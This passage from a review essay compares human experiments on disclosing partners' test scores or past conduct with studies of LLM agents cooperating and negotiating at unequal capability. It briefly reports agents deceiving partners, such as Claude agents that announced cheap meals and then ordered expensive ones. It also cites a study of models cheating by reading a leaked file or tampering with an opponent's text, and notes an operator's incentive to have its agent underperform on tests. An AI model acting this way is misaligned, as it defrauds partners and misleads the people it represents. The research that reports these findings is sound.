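Here lower scorers look more cooperative under disclosure, since fewer of them always defect. In the second half, the share of lower scorers who always cooperated rose from 2% to 24%, but this result depends on which strategies the analysis allows. When Lambrecht and colleagues fit eight strategies instead of four, nobody always cooperated, and the share of lower scorers using the lenient tit-for-two-tats rose from 11% to 21%.

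The table also fits poorly with the fall in cooperative openings among higher scorers. Constant defection is the only one of the four strategies that opens with defection, and its share rose by just one percentage point. This may be partly because the method counts any choice that fits none of the strategies as an error, and errors were somewhat more common under disclosure. The estimated shares are also imprecise.

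### Was it distrust?

Disclosure did not remove the incentive to cooperate. Against a partner who uses grim trigger, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

48/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08. The actual δ was 0.75. At that value a player expects 192 units from continued cooperation and 125 from defecting, whatever either player scored on the test. This differs from the running example, in which disclosure ends cooperation by showing that a partner's help is worth too little.

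Lambrecht and colleagues attribute the result to lost trust in the partner's competence. A higher scorer may doubt that a lower scorer can follow a strategy without mistakes, or understands why gaining 2 now isn't worth losing 23 in every later round. This would fit the earlier finding that higher-scoring players are less forgiving in mixed groups.

The data don't show why behavior changed. The experiment's timeline includes no stage at which participants stated what they expected their partners to do. Given the payoffs, distrust would also have to be strong to explain opening with defection. If the partner either uses grim trigger or always defects, opening with cooperation earns 13 units less than defecting against a defector and 67 more against a grim-trigger player, so it is worthwhile when the chance of meeting a grim-trigger player is above about 16%. If the cooperative partner uses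 tit-for-tat instead, a player can defect once and then restore cooperation, which raises the required chance to about a third.

Lower scorers were much more reliable than that. When scores were hidden, about 75% of them used strategies that open with cooperation. Ignoring errors, a player facing lower scorers' estimated mix of strategies would expect about 166 units per game from opening with cooperation and then using tit-for-tat, compared with about 140 from defecting first and then trying to restore cooperation. Higher scorers who held back out of distrust were probably too pessimistic.

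They may have had other reasons. Lambrecht and colleagues mention that higher scorers might expect lower scorers to cooperate unconditionally, in which case defecting would earn 50 a round instead of 48. Because both players saw the scores, a higher scorer might also expect the lower scorer to anticipate distrust and defect first. Participants also saw their own standing as well as their partner's, so some of the change could come from learning how well they themselves had done.

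Another reason for caution is that each condition had only three sessions. Participants in a session all play with one another, so a few early defectors can lower cooperation throughout the group. The regressions account for repeated choices by the same person, but with so few sessions they can't fully separate the effect of disclosure from differences between groups. In the first round of the session, the average difference between conditions was too small to distinguish from chance. By about the tenth game, it had grown to around 15 percentage points.

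The experiment drew its participants from university subject pools and studied one kind of ability, skill at reasoning about the game. It also showed people their partner's score before play instead of letting them learn the partner's ability by playing. This may matter, because a player who sees a low score and defects in the first round provokes retaliation, and may never find out that the partner would have cooperated.

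### The same scores in coordination games

Another 330 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt took the same test and then played one of two versions of the battle of the sexes, a game in which each player chooses between two options and both get nothing unless their choices match. One match gives the first player 48 and the second player less, and the other does the reverse. The fair solution is to alternate between the two matches.

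In the less unequal version, the less favored player got 25. In the more unequal version, that player got only 12. The effects of disclosure were:

| | Less favored player gets 25 | Less favored player gets 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scorer insists on own preferred option | 6 points more often | No clear change |
| Pair settles on lower scorer's preferred outcome | 6 points less often | 5 points more often |
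| Choices match | 5 points less often | No clear change |
| Lower scorer's earnings per round | Down 2.2 | Up 1.9 |

In the less unequal game, higher scorers tried to get their preferred outcome but did not reach it more often, because the players' choices matched less often. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that in the more unequal game, lower scorers have more to lose by giving in, and that higher scorers don't insist because they expect resistance.

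The less unequal game also provides the paper's clearest evidence that people respond to a partner's score. Many participants with middling scores were the higher scorer in some pairs and the lower scorer in others. When scores were visible, the same person was about 9 percentage points more likely to insist on their preferred option with a lower-scoring partner than with a higher-scoring one. This difference did not appear when scores were hidden. A person's own score was the same in both kinds of pair, so knowing it can't explain the difference.

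The overall effects on coordination are less certain because results differed between the two cities. In the more unequal game, disclosure reduced the odds of matching by about 20% in Frankfurt (p < 0.1) and raised them by about 46% in Heidelberg (p < 0.05), so the overall result of "no clear change" comes from averaging opposite estimates. In the less unequal game, disclosure reduced the odds by about 39% in Frankfurt, where only two of the ten sessions took place. The reduction in Heidelberg was too small to distinguish from chance.

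### Sorting people without telling them

A low score can help predict how a person will play. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, separated participants into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them how the groups were formed. The payoffs and the chance of another round were the same as in the disclosure experiment.

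The higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the first few games. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring ones. Proto and colleagues attribute much of the difference to lower-scoring players being more likely to defect in the round after both players had cooperated. These small lapses accumulated as partners responded to them. The researchers compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it.

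Two further comparisons support this account. In a stag hunt, where a player gains nothing by departing from mutual cooperation, both groups cooperated equally well. When the chance of another round fell to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one higher-scoring session, so higher scorers were not simply more cooperative by nature. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, but it required more trust. By the same calculation as before, a player would need to believe there was at least about a 38% chance that the partner uses grim trigger, up from 16%.

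Lower scorers did better in sessions that included people of all scores. In these mixed sessions, cooperation rose over time among both the upper and the lower half, though it was consistently higher in the upper half. In the lower-scoring groups, cooperation was about 14% lower than in the mixed sessions, and each player earned about 3.5 units less per round.

How unreliable a lower scorer is therefore depends partly on the other players. If higher scorers defect first when they see a low score, they make it harder for lower scorers to learn to cooperate. Mixed groups did well when nobody knew the scores, so the harm in the disclosure experiment seems to come from people knowing about the differences rather than from the differences themselves.

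In two early sessions, Proto and colleagues told participants their own scores and the session average. Cooperation in these sessions did not seem to differ from cooperation in the others, which is slight evidence that knowing one's own standing has little effect by itself.

### Showing players each other's past conduct

Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed reputations in the finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma*, disclosed partners' past actions rather than their reasoning ability. At Ohio State University, 264 students played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round one player, the first mover, chose before the other. Each player earned 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 12 and the other player earned 0.

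Participants played five games with different partners. They then learned that they would play five more with new partners, who might see their record from the first five. Nobody had known this beforehand, so the records show how people behaved without a reason to impress future partners. In one condition, only second movers saw their partner's record. In the other, both players did, so comparing the two conditions isolates the effect of showing first movers how their partner had behaved.

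According to the theory of Kreps and colleagues, this should not help, because a record of defecting near the end of earlier games shows that a second mover was only imitating tit-for-tat. But cooperation was somewhat higher when second movers' records were visible:

| | First movers cooperate | Second movers cooperate if the first mover does |
|---|---|---|
| First five games, both conditions | 43% | 57% |
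| Last five games, second movers' records hidden | 53% | 68% |
| Last five games, second movers' records visible | 61% | 73% |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Cox and colleagues report p-values of 0.063 and 0.071 from one-sided tests, which check only for an increase. Two-sided tests, which check for a change in either direction, give 0.126 and 0.141.

Individual first movers changed more clearly. Of those who had usually opened with defection in the first five games, 19 of 26 usually opened with cooperation once they could see second movers' records. Without the records, only 10 of 31 did.

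Cox and colleagues also emphasize that many second movers who had defected from the start became cooperators once their records were visible (12 of 26). But the switch was just as common when records stayed hidden (12 of 25), so disclosure alone can't explain it.

The paper reports that good records increased partners' trust, while bad records did not reduce it. If this pattern is general, revealing people's conduct is safer than it might seem.

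### Why news of ability and news of conduct may differ

A player's record of cooperation is direct evidence of whether they will cooperate again. A test score helps a partner predict this only if the partner also has a theory of how reasoning ability affects cooperation, and different theories lead to different conclusions. A low scorer might be erratic, easily exploited, or willing to follow a more capable partner's lead.

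A bad record also seems to be a stronger warning than a low test score, though the comparison is rough because the measures differ. When second movers' records stayed hidden, 40% of those who had defected from the start in most of their early games did so again later, compared with 11% of those who had mainly cooperated. In the test-score experiment, 25% of lower scorers and 13% of higher scorers defected constantly when scores were hidden. Even so, 60% of second movers with records of early defection later became willing to cooperate at the start, which may be one reason first movers did not hold such records against them.

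Scores also rank people, so in the experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues, one player in every pair learned that the partner was weaker. Two people can both have good records, however. About 60% of second movers in the Ohio experiment had usually begun by cooperating, so a first mover who had expected the worst would often have received good news. The two results may therefore differ because of what people learned about their partners, and not because information about conduct is always more encouraging than information about ability. People might respond differently in a group with mostly bad records, or in one where everyone had a high score.

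The games also differed, so these two experiments can't show how much of the contrast comes from the kind of information. The Ohio games had a known last round, players moved in turn, and a lone defector gained 5 on top of a payoff of 7, whereas in Heidelberg the gain was 2 on top of 48.

Everyone in both experiments could cooperate in every round, so a defection on someone's record was a choice. People may respond differently to records of results, which depend on ability as well as choice.

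## What follows for AI agents of unequal capability?

Companies have begun to let AI agents deal with one another. Walmart already uses such agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*). Most of these agents run on large language models, which differ widely in capability.

The experiments address three separate questions: whether more capable models cooperate less, whether they exploit weaker partners, and whether knowing a partner's capability changes how they play. In most of them, the game fixes how much each act of cooperation is worth, so capability means skill at playing, as in the experiments with intelligence tests, rather than the value of an agent's help, as in the running example.

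### Do more capable models cooperate less?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the weaker GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, in every possible combination, each instructed to maximize its own points. In single rounds, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

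Defection is what these instructions call for when there is no later round. Tewolde and colleagues therefore added mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile for a self-interested player:

- In repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- In reputation, players get new partners every round and see a record of each partner's last few rounds. A fuller version of the record also covers the partner's earlier partners.
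- A mediator is a third party that chooses an action for every player that delegates to it, depending on who else has delegated.
- A contract commits players to payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the table, 0% means that everyone earns what they would if all defected, and 100% what they would if all cooperated.

| Mechanism | Average earnings, all models equally common | After selection |
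|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Repetition thus loses much of its effect when partners change every round, even if records follow the players. Contrary to what the theory would suggest, the models cooperated less with a partner whose record showed cooperation in the last round than with one that had no history. People cooperate more when another round is more likely, but the models cooperated more under reputation when future rounds were less likely, and changing that likelihood made no difference under repetition.

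The payoffs may also have contributed. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 (c) and the partner gains 2 (b), so b is exactly 2c. Under Heller and Mohlin's condition, records of both sides' actions can support full cooperation when b is above 2c but not when it is below. This suggests that records might work better in a game with a higher b.

The last column of the table shows what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earn more. Cooperation becomes almost complete, apparently in part because weaker models lose users. Under repetition, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B would earn only 64% and 62% against the final population, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning. High cooperation after users switch is therefore poor evidence that strong and weak models can keep cooperating with each other.

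An earlier experiment seemed to show that reasoning itself makes models selfish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6 before the group shared them. Agents could also join an institution whose members could reward or punish one another. Average contributions ranged from 13.7 to 18.7 tokens for four models without built-in reasoning, and from 5.4 to 12.6 for the reasoning models.

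Within one reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, however, the relation was reversed. It contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although results at high varied a great deal. Its earnings nevertheless fell from 43.7 to 37.0 a round. Since each agent gets 40 when nobody contributes or punishes, the model at its high setting seems to have lost more through punishment than it gained through cooperation.

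Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not tell their models what to aim for, and whether models are told this can matter more than which model is used. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, every player lost its remaining units with probability p. When p is zero, contributing is a pure loss, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 20.9 units on average and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20.0, about an equal share of the target. Making the wording neutral had little effect on its own, but when Huynh and colleagues also told the models that only their own payoff mattered, the averages fell to 0.3 and 1.4.

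A model that shares equally when nobody has stated a goal may be following a default. Four of the five models in this experiment contributed nearly the same amount at every positive level of risk, although reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only when the risk p is at least one half.

Capability helps when it is hard to work out how to cooperate. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied groups that harvest a shared resource that grows back. The agents did not know the payoff formula, but they could see how others fared, punish them and vote on a common rule. Each condition had ten runs of up to 50 rounds. When the resource grew back quickly, groups running on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, often reached the limit and lasted significantly longer than those running on any other model. Groups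 running on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds.

When the resource grew back slowly, the larger models lasted longer if they started with altruistic norms, while the smaller ones collapsed early regardless of their starting norms. But only one pair, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, differed significantly in that setting, so the contrast between large and small models is tentative.

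The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that more capable models cooperate less. A literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests that more capable models play closer to equilibrium. That would mean more defection in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but in a repeated game both cooperation and defection can be equilibria.

### Do stronger models exploit weaker partners?

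Stronger models often get better terms in bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In two of four parallel markets, each employee had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price in these markets was $12.

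The people on the losing side didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of 28 people who had each model once in these two markets, 17 preferred the Opus outcome and 11 the Haiku one, a split that could easily arise by chance. This matters for the theory because punishment and partner choice protect only agents or owners that can tell when they are doing badly.

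Liang and Xu's larger experiment shows that capability does not always decide who gets more. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9% of the joint gain and the weaker GPT-5-mini took 35.2%. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' top models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%.

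An agent that gets a smaller share of a gain still benefits, but the least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which covers 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, weaker bargainers did better only on high-value items, where there was more room for a deal.

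These negotiations end with one contract, so they don't show whether a weak model would learn to resist. *When Agents Lie* (2026) comes closer, with a ten-round game in which diners announce and then choose a cheap or an expensive meal. In one group, the Claude agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. The single Llama agent kept choosing cheap meals for all ten rounds, whereas a player using grim trigger would have stopped after the first. The Llama agent earned 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. If everyone chooses the expensive meal, each earns 2.00.

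Low capability may not have caused this failure, since the models also come from different companies. The paper attributes the gap to how different models respond to announcements, and warns that the gap depends on the game. A single Claude agent among GPT agents earned exactly what they did.

The most generous agent can also be the one that earns the least. In 1,500 games that mixed two models, Huynh and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 contributed the most and earned less than every other model it played with. When one GPT-5.6 Luna agent played with five Grok agents, it contributed only 10.5 units, about half an equal share. Qwen3-235B harmed its groups by being unreliable. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of the six, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round, even when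 the group needed one more equal share from everyone.

A stronger partner may simply help when players have no conflicting interests. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports results from Hanabi, a card game in which the whole team gets one score. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini agents averaged 14.9, and teams of only o4-mini agents averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents scored between the two, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary.

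### Does knowing a partner's capability change play?

The most direct test, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), measured how often five models cheated in two-player games. They could cheat by reading a leaked file with the opponent's instructions or by tampering with the text the opponent saw. The opponent was always a copy of the same model, but the experimenters described it as very weak, very capable or cutting-edge, or gave no description. For most models, the description changed the rate of cheating by less than one standard error.

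Models adjust to a partner's identity when their task is to help that partner. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model explained mathematics problems to another, which then solved them. Telling the first model which solver it was helping raised the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10%, partly because the explanations became more structured. Strong solvers gained almost nothing. The explaining model gave up nothing by helping, so the result shows that models can use information about ability, but not how they use it when interests conflict.

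A model may cooperate more or less depending on who it thinks its partner is, but not necessarily because of the partner's capability. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) ran a 20-round public goods game in which models could contribute up to 10 points a round. They told each model either that its opponent was "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was the same model. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were both instructed to value collective welfare, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less when told it was playing itself. When both had selfish instructions, it contributed 3.0 points more. These differences shrank to 0.5 and 0.1 points, respectively, after the researchers reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders in each round and stopped asking for reasons.

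Accurate knowledge of a partner may also fail to benefit an agent. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that models with information about a negotiating partner's priorities act on it but do not reliably gain from it. Whether the same holds for information about a partner's capability is an open question.

None of these experiments varied both a partner's real capability and the other side's knowledge of it in repeated play. Choi and colleagues varied both, but only for one-time help with nothing at stake between the two models. Without a repeated-play experiment that varies both, nobody can tell whether the harm that visible test scores caused among human players would also occur among AI agents.

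### How AI agents differ from the players in the theory

Anyone who knows which model an AI agent runs on can look up that model's test results before the first round. If both agents know both models' names, their abilities are close to common knowledge from the start. In the theory's terms, this is disclosure, and it leaves the agents less to learn through play.

Current models are poor at identifying another model when its name is missing. Choi and colleagues asked models to identify which family of models had written a text. The models were right 33.8% of the time when the writer was older than their training data, and 14.9% when it was newer. Many recognized over 90% of the texts from their own family, but on a measure that also penalizes false alarms, the GPT models scored only 0.37 out of 1 for mathematics answers. Models that tended to name their own family whatever they read would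 produce this pattern.

An agent's name can also mislead its partners, because tools, instructions and updates change what the agent can do, and partners may see none of them. The closest match in the theory is Mailath and Samuelson's model of a firm whose owner may change without customers noticing. In the earlier illustration, with success rates of 0.9 for high-ability agents and 0.4 for low-ability ones, three successes raised a partner's belief that an agent had high ability from 0.5 to 0.92. Suppose the operator has a 5% chance each round of replacing the system under the same name, and half of all replacements have high ability. Without new evidence, the belief falls to 0.75 after ten rounds and 0.65 after twenty.

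Old failures become less informative in the same way. Two failures in a row lower the belief to 0.03, but nine rounds later it is back at 0.20, high enough for an agent with δ = 0.5 in the running example to try cooperating again. This implies, again as an inference from theory, that a permanent record of failure is a poor fit for AI agents unless it identifies the version that failed.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models detect a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds. A loss of capability may take longer to detect, because it shows only in results, and a few poor results can be due to bad luck.

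The theory treats patience (δ) as a trait of the player. Liang and Xu point out that a company can instead write any level of patience into its agent's instructions, whatever delay really costs the company. In their experiment, the two sides' stated patience accounted for 90% of the variation they could explain in how the gains were divided. If the instructions are secret, the partner doesn't know the agent's patience or its ability, and Maor and Solan's results on unknown discount factors become relevant.

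#### Copies that share a reputation

An observer has reason to treat evidence about one copy of a model as evidence about the others. We can infer from the running example that this could extend cooperation to weak partners. Suppose a company runs two copies of a high-ability agent at δ = 0.5, one with a high-ability partner and one with a low-ability partner. Considered alone, the second copy does better to defect, since it gets 1.5 from defecting and 1 from cooperating. But if both partners stop helping as soon as either copy defects, the company gets 6 + 1 = 7 from cooperating with both and at most 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 from defecting, so it cooperates with both. One high-ability partnership could support up to four low-ability ones in this way.

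The result changes if the copies serve different owners. Each owner then keeps the gain from its own agent's defection, but the damage to the model's reputation affects everyone who uses it. Suppose that 100 other copies each have a 1% chance of defecting in any round, and that partners abandon all copies after one defection. The reputation then has only a 37% chance of surviving each round, which lowers an owner's effective δ from 0.9 to 0.33. That is enough to sustain help for a high-ability partner but not for a low-ability one. Partners would do better to keep a common record of what a model can do and a separate record of how each owner's agent behaves.

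Copies might also cooperate because they expect to act alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers about 53,000 plays of various games, finds that models can take partial advantage of knowing they face a copy of themselves, but only in games that reward matching actions. They do badly when the best result requires the two copies to take different roles. The study finds no trend with model size.

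### Declaring and verifying capability

Some systems for connecting AI agents let each agent describe its own skills. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, the agent's operator publishes this description on an "agent card".

Theory gives little reason to trust such a description by itself. In the running example at δ = 0.5, a low-ability agent that admits its type gets no help. If it claims high ability, a high-ability partner gives it help worth 4 before finding out. Both types therefore make the same claim, and partners learn nothing from it. In the ratchet models, an able agent instead has an incentive to hide its skills, because it can expect its partner to demand more if it declares them.

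A deposit could make a claim of high ability credible. Suppose an agent forfeits a little more than 4 if its first help is less than it promised. A low-ability agent would then lose by lying, while a high-ability agent would lose the deposit only if it failed by accident. This too is an inference from the example.

Models also describe themselves inconsistently. In *RealityTest* (2026), 17 text models disclosed their identity when asked directly at rates ranging from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question explained 26% of the variation and the choice of model 18%. The study tested identity rather than skill, but its results suggest that a protocol should not depend on agents' answers about themselves.

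A verified record avoids this problem if it gives the date of the test and describes the system that will do the work, including its tools, instructions and version. The test should also be one that the agent had reason to pass. Deb and Stewart's examiner learns nothing from a task that candidates prefer to fail. Similarly, an operator that expects success to bring harder demands may not want its agent to do well.

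A further risk of verification is that other agents can use a record that reliably identifies weak agents to choose whom to exploit, for instance by offering them loss-making contracts. In the experiment on cheating, models told that their opponent was very weak cheated about as often as the rest, which is somewhat reassuring. But those models saw no evidence that the opponent was weak, and a verified record might have more effect.

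Records of conduct need as much care. The human experiments suggest that they are safer to reveal than test scores, but they were the least effective of Tewolde and colleagues' mechanisms, and adding detail made them worse. A short record could show whether an agent cooperated with cooperative partners and omit how it treated defectors. Heller and Mohlin found that this arrangement can always support full cooperation, but no experiment described here has tested it with AI agents.

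### Coarse or delayed disclosure

A verifier can also choose how much to reveal. In an earlier version of the running example, δ is 0.5, only 10% of agents have high ability, and agents cannot see what single acts of help are worth. No pair can cooperate in that version without disclosure, and disclosing exact scores makes cooperation possible in only 1% of pairs.

Now suppose that the verifier uses a lenient test, which all 10 high-ability agents and 40 of the 90 low-ability agents pass, and publishes only who passed. Help from an agent that passed is worth (10 × 4 + 40 × 1.5)/50 = 2 on average, which is just enough. Any two agents that passed can then cooperate, and they make up 25% of pairs. Even high-ability agents do better on average, with 0.5 a round instead of 0.3. (This calculation is an illustration, not a published result.)

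| What the verifier publishes | Pairs that can cooperate | High-ability agent's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 |
| Exact ability | 1% | 0.3 |
| Pass or fail on a lenient test | 25% | 0.5 |

The coarse label loses its advantage once agents can choose partners. High-ability agents would then prefer exact scores, because they could find one another and get 3 a round. The label also fails if the agent's name reveals more than the label does. For AI agents, a coarse label would therefore have to replace the model's name, and partners would have to be unable to work out the name from what the agent writes.

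Disclosure is harder to delay when companies publish test results on the day they release a model. Test results for a particular agent with its own tools and instructions could still be delayed. In the running example, low-ability agents cooperate before disclosure only if disclosure is unlikely to come soon, so a known publication date would give them a reason to defect in the round just before it, much as a known last round does.

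### Contracts and payments

Contracts make cooperation depend less on what agents believe about each other. In the running example, a binding contract that makes a defector pay its partner at least 1 removes the gain from defecting, whatever δ is. Two low-ability agents then get 0.5 a round each, and a high-ability agent has a reason to help a low-ability partner even if neither threatens to end the relationship. This suggests that disclosure would no longer end cooperation in these pairs, though it could change the terms that agents are willing to accept.

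Current models can write such contracts for simple games. In the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, each model proposed terms and the players voted on them. Cooperating was at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did, under 94% of the proposals in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. Because players needed only one good proposal, a strong model could supply the terms for a weaker one. Mediators were harder for weak models to use. GPT-4o often failed to delegate to the winning mediator and earned only 24% with mediators, compared with 45% with contracts.

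Contracts divided the gains unevenly. On the scale used above, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114%, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts. As in Liang and Xu's negotiations, the more capable model did not always get more.

A contract can also depend only on results that the parties can observe. If it penalizes failure because nobody can see effort, the penalties fall hardest on agents that often fail despite trying, as in the earlier example of punishment after failures. A fixed payment to the weaker agent could offset this burden if both sides knew its ability. But if ability is hidden, a high-ability agent would have a reason to pose as a weaker one to collect the payment.

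Liang and Xu recommend giving the weakest models an automatic check that rejects any contract on which the model's owner would lose money. The check needs no information about the partner's capability, so it works even when the partner's name, tools and instructions are hidden. It prevents losses, but it does not stop a stronger partner from taking nearly all the gain.
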